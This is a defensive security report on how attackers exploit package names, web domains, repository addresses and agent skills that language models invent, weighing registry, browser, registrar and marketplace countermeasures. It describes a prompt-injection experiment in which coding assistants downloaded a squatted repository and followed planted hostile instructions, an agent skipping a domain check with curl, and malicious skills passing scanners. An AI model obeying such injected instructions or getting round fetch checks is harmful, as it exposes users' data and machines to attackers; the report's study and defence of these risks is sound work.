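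### Why "does it exist?" is the wrong test

Checking that a package exists stops working once an attacker has registered the name. It also fails when a model gives the name of a real but unrelated package.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu give as examples of what models invent, and found that all four exist on PyPI:

| Name | What is there | What the user probably wants |
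|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last released in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last released in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `pil` | A long-dormant project | `pillow` |

Raj and Sahu describe packages like these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. At least three of the four can't be examples of slopsquatting, because their last releases came years before anyone described the technique. A programmer who installs one gets the wrong package but not necessarily a dangerous one.

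This affects how to read Raj and Sahu's most striking result, that half of their program's flags (90 of 179) were for packages that already existed on PyPI. The four names in the table account for 52 of those 90, and `pil` alone for 36. Some of the flags may not be model errors. When the program reads the correct statement `import PIL`, it finds that `pil` exists on PyPI, so it never reaches the step that would match the import to Pillow.

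The test can also flag correct code, such as an import of `@ember/service`. Schipper collected 121 install commands that coding agents had proposed on one computer in August 2026. This tiny sample named 34 different packages, and the only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished tool, so an existence check would have raised one false alarm. An early version of Schipper's script also mistook the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and an existence check would have approved all three because they were registered.

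Information about the publisher is a better guide. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link supply 82% of the information it uses, though an attacker can fake both. A web search may not expose the fake. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs Socket, says that Google's AI-generated summaries have included praise for squatted packages, repeated from the packages' own descriptions. The safest check is to copy the package name from the documentation of the tool one wants, though this fails when the documentation contains a wrong name.

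### Waiting before installing

Some package managers can refuse recent releases. pnpm, for instance, lets users set a minimum age for the versions it installs. The delay is meant to give scanners and researchers time to find malware.

This works well against attacks that defenders catch quickly. CloudSEK describes a set of malicious npm packages, mostly one-letter misspellings of popular libraries, that lasted 84 minutes. A one-day limit would have protected everyone who used it. The limit applies to each version separately, so an attacker can't get around it by publishing an empty package early and adding malware months later.

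A week's delay fails when nobody finds the malware in that time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. An attacker who uses an invented name also loses little by waiting a week, because models may keep recommending the name for as long as people use those models.

Other checks at installation have similar gaps. Aikido's SafeChain compares each package with a database of known threats, so it can miss new malware. The `npx` install prompt shows the package's name and version but not who published it or when. Blocking the scripts that packages run during installation does not stop code that runs when a program first loads the package.

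### The npm flood of August 2026

In August 2026, attackers used that last gap to flood npm with malicious packages. The campaign became known as slopsquatting, but there is little evidence that models had invented the packages' names.

The "slopsquatting" label comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. In the text, however, OpenSourceMalware writes only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, a remark that The Hacker News (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul McCarty. OpenSourceMalware does not report asking any model for packages to see whether it suggested these names.

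Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 packages and doesn't mention invented names. It describes an attacker who automated the work by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words. One resulting name was similar to `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`. Few programmers are likely to ask a question that would lead a model to suggest that name.

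An older technique, dependency confusion, explains the names at least as well. Companies often use private packages whose names exist only on their own servers. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, some package managers will fetch the attacker's package instead. Many of the August packages had version numbers beginning with 35, which is unusually high for new software, and OpenSourceMalware found the addresses of Russian financial companies in the malware. This explanation is also untested, but it accounts for more of the details.

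Whatever the names were for, the campaign shows how attackers get around registries' tools. Each account published only a few packages, so removing an account took down only those few. The attacker varied the code slightly between packages, which defeats scanners that look for exact matches. A list of prohibited names would have been out of date within hours, since the attacker could generate new names at will.

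Scanners caught part of it early. OSV's *MAL-2026-11535* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, shows that Amazon's scanner had identified `bigops-backend` as malicious by the evening of 4 August. According to Sonatype, OpenSourceMalware reported the same package on 5 August.

### Which invented names people can register, and which they did

In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket an early list of names that all five models invent. At the time, Churilov counted 109 Python names, and PyPI's prohibited list and normalisation rules left 41 of them open to registration. Socket found that outsiders could claim 12 of the 18 npm names. The other six were the four `@ember` names, a real package and a placeholder.

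If the figure of 109 is right, PyPI's existing rules had already blocked about three fifths of the names, although PyPI didn't design the rules for this purpose. But Churilov's corrected list has only 88 Python names, and nobody outside PyPI knows how many of the 41 are among them. All 12 npm names are still on the corrected list.

In November 2026 Churilov checked all 2,282 invented names and found that 25 of them, or 1.1%, had gained an owner since the spring.

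| What was under the name | Registrations |
|---|---|
| Files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| Malware, which npm had replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| An empty package, described as a name reservation | 1 |
| An empty package with no stated purpose | 1 |

The 2,282 names include some that the registries' rules already block, so the rate among names that an outsider could claim must be higher than 1.1%. If the rules block the same share of the full set as they did of the early list, that rate is between 2% and 3%.

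Churilov could also check whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, because the early list was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November. People registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who want to share such lists, but the study was small and could reliably have detected an effect only if publication had raised the registration rate to about 10%.

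### What blocking every name would achieve

If the registries had blocked all 2,282 names in April, they would have prevented 25 registrations, about one for every 91 names blocked. One of the 25 was malicious and two were empty when Churilov checked. The contents of the other 22 are unknown, so the block would have stopped between 1 and 23 malicious packages.

The same uncertainty applies to false alarms. Between 2 and 24 of the 25 registrations were harmless, so the share of false alarms is between 8% and 96%. The 2,257 names that nobody registered don't count as false alarms, because blocking an unwanted name inconveniences no one. The registries could have wrongly turned away at most 24 honest registrants in six months, each of whom could have picked another name.

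The figures can't show how much harm the block would have prevented, because that depends on how many people would have installed the malicious packages, which Churilov didn't measure. Six months is also a short time, since models may keep recommending the same names for years.

A shorter list would be easier to maintain but might miss the attacks. Blocking only the 104 names that all five models invent would have stopped one registration, and that package was empty. The one known malicious package used a name that at least one of the five models never produced. In theory, the most common invented names are the most useful to an attacker, but there have been too few registrations so far to tell whether attackers choose them.

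Registries could also hold these names for review instead of blocking them. Twenty-five registrations in six months is about one a week, which a person could easily inspect. But the work would grow with the list. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 invented names from 16 models in 2024. If people registered 1.1% of those every six months, reviewers would have to inspect about 12 a day.

### Volunteers who reserve names

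Some people block invented names themselves rather than wait for the registries. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a Python programmer announced SquatGuard, a project that registers package names beginning with `mcp-` before attackers can. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools, and a model can easily make up names that combine `mcp-` with a noun.

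The response to the announcement was mostly hostile. One participant replied that the people who rely on models, not PyPI, are responsible for invented names. Others pointed out that anyone with a legitimate project whose name starts with `mcp-` would now have to ask the volunteers for the name, and that an attacker could ask too, with a convincing story. The same risks exist for other names, which the volunteers had left alone.

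Reserving names in bulk also seems to break PyPI's rules. *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017) sets out who may keep a name on the registry. Under a draft posted to a Python mailing list as *RFC*, a package that is empty or has no functionality counts as name squatting, and the registry will remove it. A participant who had once tried well-meant mass squatting advised SquatGuard to ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead.

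PyPI seems to enforce the rule selectively. It removed the 1,525 empty projects of 2025, but the administrator who answered the reports about `nuumpy` was willing to leave most suspicious-looking projects alone. PyPI's support system has a separate category for mass name squatting, which suggests that the number of names someone holds matters. Purpose may matter too. When the rule was under discussion, Dower, who had reserved the name `microsoft`, wrote in *RFC* (2017) that an owner who could give a reason and answer messages would probably have no trouble. By that standard, SquatGuard might be allowed to keep a few names, though probably not a whole family of names.

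Prohibition is also the safer method for users. Trying to install a prohibited name produces an error, so the programmer or agent learns at once that something is wrong. An empty package installs normally, and an attacker who breaks into the volunteer's account can fill it with malware. But a volunteer can reserve a name within minutes of finding it, while a prohibition has to wait for an administrator.

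## How link filters, browsers and domain owners handle invented web addresses

Browsers and link filters often miss newly registered phishing sites because they depend on earlier reports of abuse. This gap matters for phantom domains, which models invent for real brands and which attackers have registered or could register. Security companies can prepare by asking models for brands' web addresses and watching for anyone who registers the invented ones. In 2026, one company used this method to identify several phishing domains weeks before attackers registered them, but it has not published its number of false alarms. Agents often fetch pages without a browser, in which case they get no browser warnings.

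### Why a new domain gets through

When someone opens a link, the browser checks the address against a list of dangerous pages and shows a warning if it finds a match. Chrome, Firefox and Safari rely on Google's list, Safe Browsing, and Microsoft Edge relies on Microsoft's SmartScreen. Many companies also filter links on their own networks, using lists from security firms. An address typically gets onto such a list in three steps:

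1. A user reports the page, or an automated crawler finds it.
2. The filter's operator examines the page and other evidence, such as who owns the domain.
3. If the page looks malicious, the operator lists the address, and browsers start to show the warning.

A newly registered domain hasn't been through any of these steps. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this a "zero-reputation bypass". In the attacks it describes, malicious pages went up within hours of registration. Attackers can also delay a listing by showing crawlers a harmless page or putting the malicious one behind a CAPTCHA.

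A domain tends to go offline quickly once it is on a blocklist. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) found in *INFERMAL* that phishing domains stayed online for about an hour on average after being listed, whether or not the researchers also reported them. That average leaves out domains that nobody took down within a month, but it still suggests that much of the danger comes before the listing.

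A filter can treat newness as a warning sign, and some corporate filters can block every recently registered domain. Like a minimum age for packages, this blocks legitimate new sites, and an attacker can wait until a domain is old enough to pass.

Filters can also analyze the page instead of the domain's history, but this is difficult. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested conventional machine-learning detectors on 19,131 real phishing sites. The detectors were right about at least 97% of harmless pages but missed at least 64% of the phishing pages. Such detectors usually learn from a small set of popular brands, so they do worse on less common ones. Language models made different mistakes, such as flagging harmless pages that request personal data.

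### How often models give wrong addresses

Netcraft, which sells a service that finds and removes phishing sites, describes a 2025 test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. It asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites, using ordinary questions such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains.

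| Who held the domain | Domains |
|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site there | 28 |
| An unrelated business | 5 |

Netcraft's test doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because the test counted each domain once however often the models gave it. Correct addresses probably came up more often than any particular wrong one, so the share of users at risk is likely to be smaller. An attacker also couldn't have registered all 28 inactive domains, since some already had owners.

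Netcraft also found a phishing link that was not invented. Someone asked Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, for the Wells Fargo login page. Although Perplexity had searched the web, its top link was a live phishing page on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. A filter that judged only the domain would have rated the link by the reputation of `google.com`, which is excellent.

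Newer models still make up domains, at least when told to list a set number. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) told four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. The table shows the share of listed domains that belonged to the brand.

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 58% |
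| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 48% |

A user asking for one login page should expect much better rates than these, because a model that must list 50 domains for a brand that has only 20 has to invent the rest. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is more worrying, because its search tool timed out for most brands and the model filled its lists with plausible domains that didn't exist. Application makers who add search to prevent invented addresses therefore also need to decide what the program does when the search fails.

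Less prominent brands fared worse in both tests. Netcraft saw more errors for credit unions and regional banks than for global companies, and the models Mashood and Nabeel tested did worst on brands with few domains, such as Fastly and Roblox.

### Unit 42's watch list

Unit 42 built a system that does what an attacker would do, but first:

1. A program researches a brand's products and writes realistic questions about its web pages, discarding any that are too similar to one another.
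2. Two models answer the questions at low, medium and high randomness, and the program collects every address they give.
3. The program gives priority to domains that both models produce, and to those that come up even at low randomness, since real users are more likely to see them.
4. It checks each address against threat databases, visits the page and compares the domain's owner with the brand. It blocks malicious addresses at once.
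5. It puts unregistered domains on a watch list and monitors feeds of new registrations.
6. When someone registers a listed domain, it raises an alert and repeats the checks. If the domain turns out to be harmless, for example because the brand bought it, the domain comes off the list.

Unit 42 ran the system on 913 brands with 685,339 prompts, about 750 per brand, and collected 2.1 million different addresses.

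| Result | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Led nowhere | 809,455 | 37.3% |
| Parked, adult or too little content to judge | 41,313 | 1.9% |
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |

An ordinary user would probably see fewer dead links than this. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, and used two small, cheap models from 2025. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which few customers would look for. As with invented package names, lowering the models' randomness didn't solve the problem. About 35% of the links were dead at the lowest setting and 43% at the highest.

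About two thirds of the malicious addresses were linked to malware and 16% to phishing. Unit 42 describes all of them as invented by the models, but a model can also repeat a malicious address from its training text or name a legitimate site that someone has since hacked. The figure of 13,229 is therefore not a reliable count of the phantom domains attackers already hold.

The watch list produced more direct evidence. Unit 42 describes six domains that attackers used. Its system had generated five of those names before the registrations it detected.

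| Target | Warning before registration |
|---|---|
| Postal service's app | 51 days |
| Sports-betting company | 45 days |
| Second sports-betting company | 40 days |
| Regional European bank | 35 days |
| Postal service's marketplace | 23 days |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | None; found 11 months late |

In the marketplace case, both models gave addresses on the same unregistered domain on 8 March 2026, at every randomness setting. On 31 March an attacker registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details and identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the same day. In the postal app case, the attacker used the domain to offer a malicious Android app with a fake 4.8-star rating.

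### How far to trust the result

Palo Alto Networks sells link filters, and Unit 42's report recommends them, so the gaps in its evidence matter.

It isn't clear whether models led the attackers to these names. Unit 42 found that the marketplace attacker had written the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, and infers that the name came from a model too. The files it describes support only the first claim. Phishers have long added words such as "login" or "business" to a brand's name, and models build addresses the same way. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 892,494 attacks in the third quarter of 2025. Many didn't involve a new domain, but with that much phishing and such a long watch list, a few matches could easily be coincidence.

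Unit 42 also argues that the models can't have learned these domains from training data, because both models came out before attackers registered the domains. But an attacker registered the UAE bank's domain on 1 April 2025, before the second model's release that June. The European bank's domain had a previous owner, so the models may have been repeating an old address.

No matter how a phisher chose a site's address, users are in danger if a model sends them there, and a watch list helps protect them. But Unit 42 does not show that any victim arrived through a model. The victims could all have come from phishing emails or text messages.

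Unit 42 also doesn't report how many false alarms it had, because it removes harmless registrations from its list without giving their number. If its 250,000 watched domains gained owners as often as Churilov's package names did, at 1.1% in six months, there would be about 2,750 alerts in that time. Unit 42 describes five successful predictions, although it may have had others.

Sorting those alerts takes work because brands register lookalike domains too, as Google did with `google2.com`. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a domain belonged to a brand, the models recognised only 9% to 26% of the brands' own domains from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 80% when it could also search the web and consult WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, and it mistook only one of 1,795 other domains for a brand's. This test overstates how useful WHOIS is, since the researchers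 had used the same records to decide who owned each domain. Owners can also hide their details, and free privacy services were available for about 97% of the malicious registrations that Nosyk and colleagues studied.

The size of the watch list is itself in doubt. Unit 42 divides the dead addresses into three groups:

| Invented part | Illustration | Share of dead addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A page on a real site | `example.com/billing-help` | 49.7% |
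| A subdomain of a real domain | `billing.example.com` | 39.5% |
| The domain itself | `example-billing.com` | 10.8% |

Unit 42 puts the number of domains an attacker could register at about 250,000, but there should be at most about 87,630. An attacker can register a domain only if nobody else has, which should limit the opportunity to the 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, and several addresses can share a domain.

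Unit 42's figure of 250,000 invented subdomains may include some on unregistered domains. In its postal marketplace case, the models gave addresses that began with `admin.` or `billing.` on a domain that nobody had registered. If it counted such addresses, the figure could be right, but Unit 42's statement that those subdomains belong to existing domains is wrong.

The breakdown also shows that the rate of dead links is a poor measure of danger, since a developer who compared only that rate would have picked the riskier model. The first model's addresses led nowhere 44.6% of the time and the second's 27.5%, but by Unit 42's figures the second model invented more domains, roughly 55,000 to the first's 33,000.

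### Buying the domains first

A brand can register a phantom domain to keep attackers from using it and to send visitors to the right page. At an assumed price of $10 a year per domain, registering all 250,000 would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $2,700 for each of the 913 brands. Registering 87,630 would cost about $876,000 a year, or $960 per brand.

Either sum is small for a large bank, but attackers pay far less because they need only one good name and can abandon it after a few days. Nearly half of the malicious domains in Nosyk and colleagues' data cost $2 or less to register. The brand has to renew every name each year, usually for more than the introductory price, and an attacker can take any name that lapses.

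Netcraft calls registering every variation impractical because models will keep generating new ones. This is a stronger objection than the price. Unit 42's list comes from two models and one set of prompts, and a different model would add other names.

Many companies haven't registered even simple misspellings of their domains. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (2016) cites a finding that 344 of the 500 most popular websites had no defensive registrations. Domains that combine a brand with another word are harder to list than misspellings. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017), a study of such domains, points out that no single algorithm can generate them all.

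Defenders can partly solve that problem by ranking invented names by how often models give them. A brand could buy the ten most common for about $100 a year. The protection would depend on whether a few names account for most of the wrong answers, as they do for packages. Unit 42 hasn't published how often each name appeared.

### Repairing dead links on real sites

Half of the dead addresses in Unit 42's data pointed to missing pages on real sites. An attacker can't register a page on someone else's domain, so these errors are mostly a nuisance, and the site's owner can fix them easily.

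A domain's owner can find invented addresses in the site's logs, which record requests for missing pages. If people keep requesting `/billing-help`, a page that has never existed and that no other site links to, a model is a likely source. The owner can then redirect those visitors to the real help page. To catch invented subdomains, the owner also needs a "wildcard" setting that sends every undefined subdomain to a server the owner controls.

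Redirecting invented addresses to a help page works better for people than for programs. An agent that sends data to such an address and gets the help page back may treat the request as successful, whereas an error would reveal the mistake. A domain owner could therefore redirect requests for ordinary pages and return errors for addresses meant for software.

Sites that let the public create pages are an exception. On Google Sites, for example, anyone can choose an unused address and publish there, as the Wells Fargo phisher did.

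### What registrars can do

Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, could refuse a suspicious name before an attacker gets it. Nosyk and colleagues tried to buy `facebook-login-page` and `office365-my-account` with various domain endings, stopping before payment. Only two of the 31 registrars in their data blocked such names, and one of those two still accepted them from an older account. Another registrar automatically suggested the Facebook name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

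A ban on registering domains that contain brand names would block many phantom domains, since models tend to build them from the brand's name. It would also block resellers, critics and sometimes the brand itself. PayPal, for instance, has used `paypal-prepaid.com` for a real product. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes the milder step of having the registrar ask the buyer for more information or check the site's content later. The organisations that run the .eu, .nl and .be endings already use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they go live.

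General checks on buyers may help more than lists of names. Nosyk and colleagues compared 14,474 phishing domains registered in 2023 and early 2024 with the policies of the registrars that sold them:

| Policy | Associated change in malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Checking the buyer's email or phone before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Restricting who may register | 63% fewer |
| Discounting the price by one more dollar | 49% more |
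| Letting programs open accounts or buy domains | about five times as many |

These correlations probably overstate what a policy would achieve if everyone adopted it, because attackers turned away by one registrar can go to another. For example, spammers moved to other domain endings after China's .cn registry tightened its rules and raised its minimum price. Restrictions also seem to put off honest buyers. In a second analysis, which included harmless domains, restrictions were associated with only 19% lower odds that a given domain was malicious.

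A registrar could instead hold only the names on a watch list like Unit 42's and review each attempt to buy one. That would affect far fewer honest buyers, but the registrar would need the list, and Unit 42 describes sharing its findings only with other security firms.

### When an agent opens the link

A program that fetches pages without a browser, as coding agents commonly do, doesn't trigger browser warnings. When Claude Code fetches a page, the request goes directly from the user's computer to the site, according to *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*. A company's network filter can still block the request, because it leaves through the company's network.

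*Inside Claude Code’s Web Tools* (2025) reports that Claude Code also checks with an Anthropic server whether a domain is allowed before fetching from it. The server's rules are opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether it would refuse a domain registered yesterday. An agent that can run commands may also be able to skip the check by downloading the page with a tool such as `curl`.

Programmers who build their own applications on Claude can use a different tool, which fetches pages from Anthropic's servers, so the company's network filter detects only a connection to Anthropic. But the tool's manual, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, describes a stricter rule. Claude may open only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, a search result or the output of certain other tools, so it can't open one it has just made up.

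| How the page is opened | Browser warning | Company's network filter | Developer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user clicks a link in a browser | Yes | Yes | Depends on the application |
| Claude Code fetches it from the user's computer | No | Yes | Asks Anthropic about the domain |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool fetches it | No | No | Allows only addresses already in the conversation |

OpenAI has a similar rule for its agents, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors to an untrusted one.

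Both companies designed these rules to stop data theft. An attacker can trick an agent into opening an address that contains a user's private information, then read it in the site's logs. The rules also stop many invented addresses as a side effect, because they hold back an unknown address until it has turned up somewhere else, unlike a reputation filter, which lets it through until someone reports it.

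That makes these checks well suited to blocking new phantom domains, though an attacker can get around them. Anthropic's tool accepts an invented address if it appears in a page the agent has already read, and invented names spread through instruction files and READMEs. It also accepts one that the user copies from Claude's answer into a new message. An attacker could pass OpenAI's check by publishing links to a phantom site and waiting for the crawler to find them. OpenAI cautions that a known address may still lead to an untrustworthy page.

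A mistake can also do more harm when an agent makes it. A person who reaches a phishing page still has to type in a password or download something, but an agent may follow instructions on the page, or send it data, without anyone looking.

### When the browser maker also develops the model

Some AI developers also make browsers. OpenAI applies its address check to pages and bookmarks that users open in its browser, Atlas. Google, which develops the Gemini models, also makes Chrome and runs Safe Browsing.

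Such a company can see both what the model suggested and what the user opened, information that is usually split between the developer and a third party. It could check every address before the model's answer reaches the user. It could also record which invented addresses people try to open and train the model to stop giving them. It would need to handle those records carefully, since they link people's conversations to their browsing.

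The developer is then dealing with its own model's errors, so the check is no longer an outside defence. It also protects fewer people than a shared list. Safe Browsing warns users of several companies' browsers about a listed site, whichever model gave them the address, but someone who copies an address from ChatGPT into Firefox loses Atlas's protection.

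## What code hosts, agent-skill marketplaces and app stores do

Code hosts and skill marketplaces could block many of the wrong addresses that models give for new projects. But the remedies researchers have proposed would also hinder honest users, and GitHub, the largest code host, regards the errors as a risk that AI tools create. ClawHub, a marketplace where agents get new skills, has tightened its rules. Unlike code hosts and skill marketplaces, app stores can refuse to distribute an AI app until its developer changes it. Apple used that power against xAI's chatbot Grok in early 2026.

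### Wrong addresses for new projects

A repository holds a project's code and its history. Its address on GitHub consists of the owner's account name and the repository's name, and any number of owners can use the same repository name. If a user tells an agent to fetch a project by name alone, the agent has to work out who owns it.

Spira and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested how well models do this. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 repositories, and put each question to each model 100 times. For five famous repositories from before 2019, the models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time. For ten popular repositories from 2025, they did so 92.4% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85% for repositories, which doesn't match this test.)

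The likely reason is that most of the new projects appeared after the models' training data ended. Every repository that a model got right was older than that model's cutoff date. The training data of a model released next year will probably cover the popular projects of 2025, but it won't cover those that become popular after training. Retraining therefore can't close this gap, although it can reduce the number of package names that a model makes up.

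Most of the wrong addresses are useless to an attacker. About 27% of the answers about new projects named an owner who didn't exist, so anyone could have opened an account under that name. Many of the others named a real account unrelated to the project, where an outsider can't publish. In a test that shows what a user might experience, the researchers told Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to fetch each of the ten new projects 50 times, running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

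| Where the agent's command pointed | Share of 500 runs |
|---|---|
| The right repository | 10.6% |
| An address that an attacker could register | 26.0% |
| Someone else's account or repository | 20.8% |
| Nowhere, because the agent gave no usable address | 42.6% |

The paper reports that Gemini CLI was wrong 82% of the time, but that figure excludes runs with no address. The 26% figure is a better measure of an attacker's opportunity.

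Agents rarely made the mistake when they searched the web first. In one set of tests with Cursor, a coding tool that can run several companies' models, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched and 0.9% when it didn't. But whether an agent searched depended on the user's wording. Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time when told to clone a project (download a copy of it) and 2% of the time when asked for the command to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, searching 21% of the time when told to clone the project and 49% when asked for the command.

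Different companies' models also make the same mistakes. For two of the ten new projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address. Spira and colleagues call registering such addresses "HalluSquatting". It is slopsquatting applied to repositories and skills, except that the attacker may be targeting the agent itself. An agent often reads the files it has just downloaded and can mistake text in them for instructions from the user, which is known as prompt injection.

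To test the whole sequence, the researchers registered one address that models invent for a popular project and put a harmless copy of the project there. Six coding assistants were given 20 attempts each, and they downloaded that copy in 20% to 65% of them. The researchers then added hostile instructions to the files on their own test machine. Every assistant followed such instructions in at least some trials, and none refused because of what the files contained.

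These rates apply to people who ask for a new project by name alone. If someone pastes the project's full address, the model doesn't have to guess it. The sample is also small, at ten repositories, and the researchers chose them because they were trending. An attacker would also choose trending projects, though, because many people are about to ask for them.

### Wrong names for skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent follows to do a particular task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, gets its skills from ClawHub, which held more than 56,000 at the time of the study. A user can type "install" and a skill's title, and the agent converts the title into ClawHub's identifier for that skill.

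Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each, and in 127 of the 140 attempts the agent asked for an identifier that nobody had registered. They had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so this isn't the error rate for a typical skill. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. Four models tried to install it ten times each. None got the right skill, and 38 of the 40 attempts produced the same unregistered name.

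ClawHub itself contributed to these errors in three ways:

- Agents dropped words from skills' names, most often the word "skill". The researchers blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the agent reads before every install and which repeats that word throughout. The agent seems to learn from it that the word is filler.
- Some skills have a title that bears little resemblance to their identifier. A user who copies the title from ClawHub's own catalogue gives the agent a name that matches no identifier.
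- ClawHub's search ranked some skills badly. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English request didn't return the right skill anywhere in the top ten results.

The first two failures are unusual in this report because the third party could remove the cause without waiting for models to improve. ClawHub could rewrite its guide and ask publishers to choose identifiers that match their titles. The third failure limits what an agent can gain by searching first, because searching helps only if it returns the right skill.

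### One owner for each name

Spira and colleagues suggest three things platforms could do. One is to make names unique, so that once a project called `example` exists on GitHub, nobody else can create a repository with that name. A model that gives the wrong owner for `example` would then send the agent to an address that can't exist, and the command would fail harmlessly.

This would break a basic part of how people work on GitHub. A programmer who wants to improve someone else's project usually makes a personal copy, called a fork, changes it and offers the changes back to the owner. The fork normally keeps the original's name. Copying does spread errors, as Eriksen found with `react-codeshift`, but most forks are harmless and open-source projects depend on them. GitHub could exempt forks, but an attacker could then fork the real project under the wrong owner's name and add hostile instructions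 to the copy.

Millions of unrelated projects also share ordinary names such as `website` or `notes`. If names had to be unique, the first person to take `website` would keep everyone else from using it, and an attacker who heard of a project before its launch could take its name.

Unique names haven't protected PyPI, because attackers can register names nobody has taken. Unique repository names wouldn't protect GitHub either, because models sometimes get the repository's name wrong as well as the owner's. For one of the new projects, Gemini's most common answer got both wrong.

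### Reserving likely mistakes

The second remedy is for the platform to register the wrong names that models are likely to give and redirect them to the right project. This is more practical, because many of the wrong addresses follow a pattern that anyone can work out from the project's name without asking a model. GitHub also publishes the list of trending projects that an attacker would start from, so it could reserve a project's likely wrong addresses before listing it.

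The study's data suggest that reserving addresses would work well for some projects and poorly for others. For five of the ten new repositories, the most common answer across the six models was an address that anyone could register, and it made up 23% to 35% of answers about that project. Reserving those five addresses would have removed the best targets for half the sample. For the other five projects, the most common address that an outsider could register ranked between seventh and tenth, so GitHub would have to reserve more addresses for much less benefit.

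(The paper's ranking of targets has a flaw. For three of the ten projects, the top "squatting candidate" is the project's correct address. The researchers' estimate that five registrations could intercept up to 84% of wrong answers comes from one of those three, so it is probably too high.)

If GitHub reserved an owner's name, it would keep that name from any person or company who might want it, including the project's own maintainers. GitHub could avoid this by reserving only the combination of owner and repository. It already does this similarly when the owner of a heavily used repository changes their account name, retiring the old combination so that nobody can recreate it.

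ClawHub, too, redirects a skill's old identifier to the new one when a publisher renames the skill, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*. It could also redirect identifiers that models get wrong, but it can't redirect every title to a single skill, because several skills may share a title.

To redirect a name, the platform must decide which project the user meant, and sometimes nobody can tell. One of the ten repositories has a name that clashes with another project's, and agents that searched the web before fetching it still went wrong about half the time. If GitHub redirected the name to one of the two projects, users looking for the other would get the wrong code with GitHub's apparent approval. With skills, the choice also has commercial consequences, because a plain descriptive name for a calendar or web-search skill is valuable, and whichever publisher receives the redirect takes users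 from its competitors.

The platform could instead block the name, as PyPI does with prohibited names, and avoid having to decide who gets it. But an agent may respond to the error by guessing again, and its next guess may be a name that nobody has reserved.

### Scanning for hostile instructions

The third remedy is to inspect what people publish and remove anything that tries to hijack an agent. ClawHub already does this because it had a malware problem from its first weeks. The security company Bitdefender reported in early February 2026 that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. A later count cited by Spira and colleagues reached 824. The publishers mostly relied on tempting descriptions, and there is no sign that they used names invented by models.

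ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check new skills. According to OpenClaw's *VirusTotal Partnership*, ClawHub automatically approves skills that look harmless, keeps those that look suspicious available with a warning, and blocks downloads of those that look malicious. ClawHub has since added more scanners, including its own, ClawScan, which compares what a skill does with what its description promises. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists prompt injection among the risks ClawScan looks for, and warns users that passing doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

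The security company Trail of Bits wrote four openly malicious skills and tried them on ClawHub's scanners, a scanner made by Cisco and the three scanners used by another marketplace, skills.sh. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that each of these defences passed malicious skills as safe. Three of the four skills took less than an hour to devise and write.

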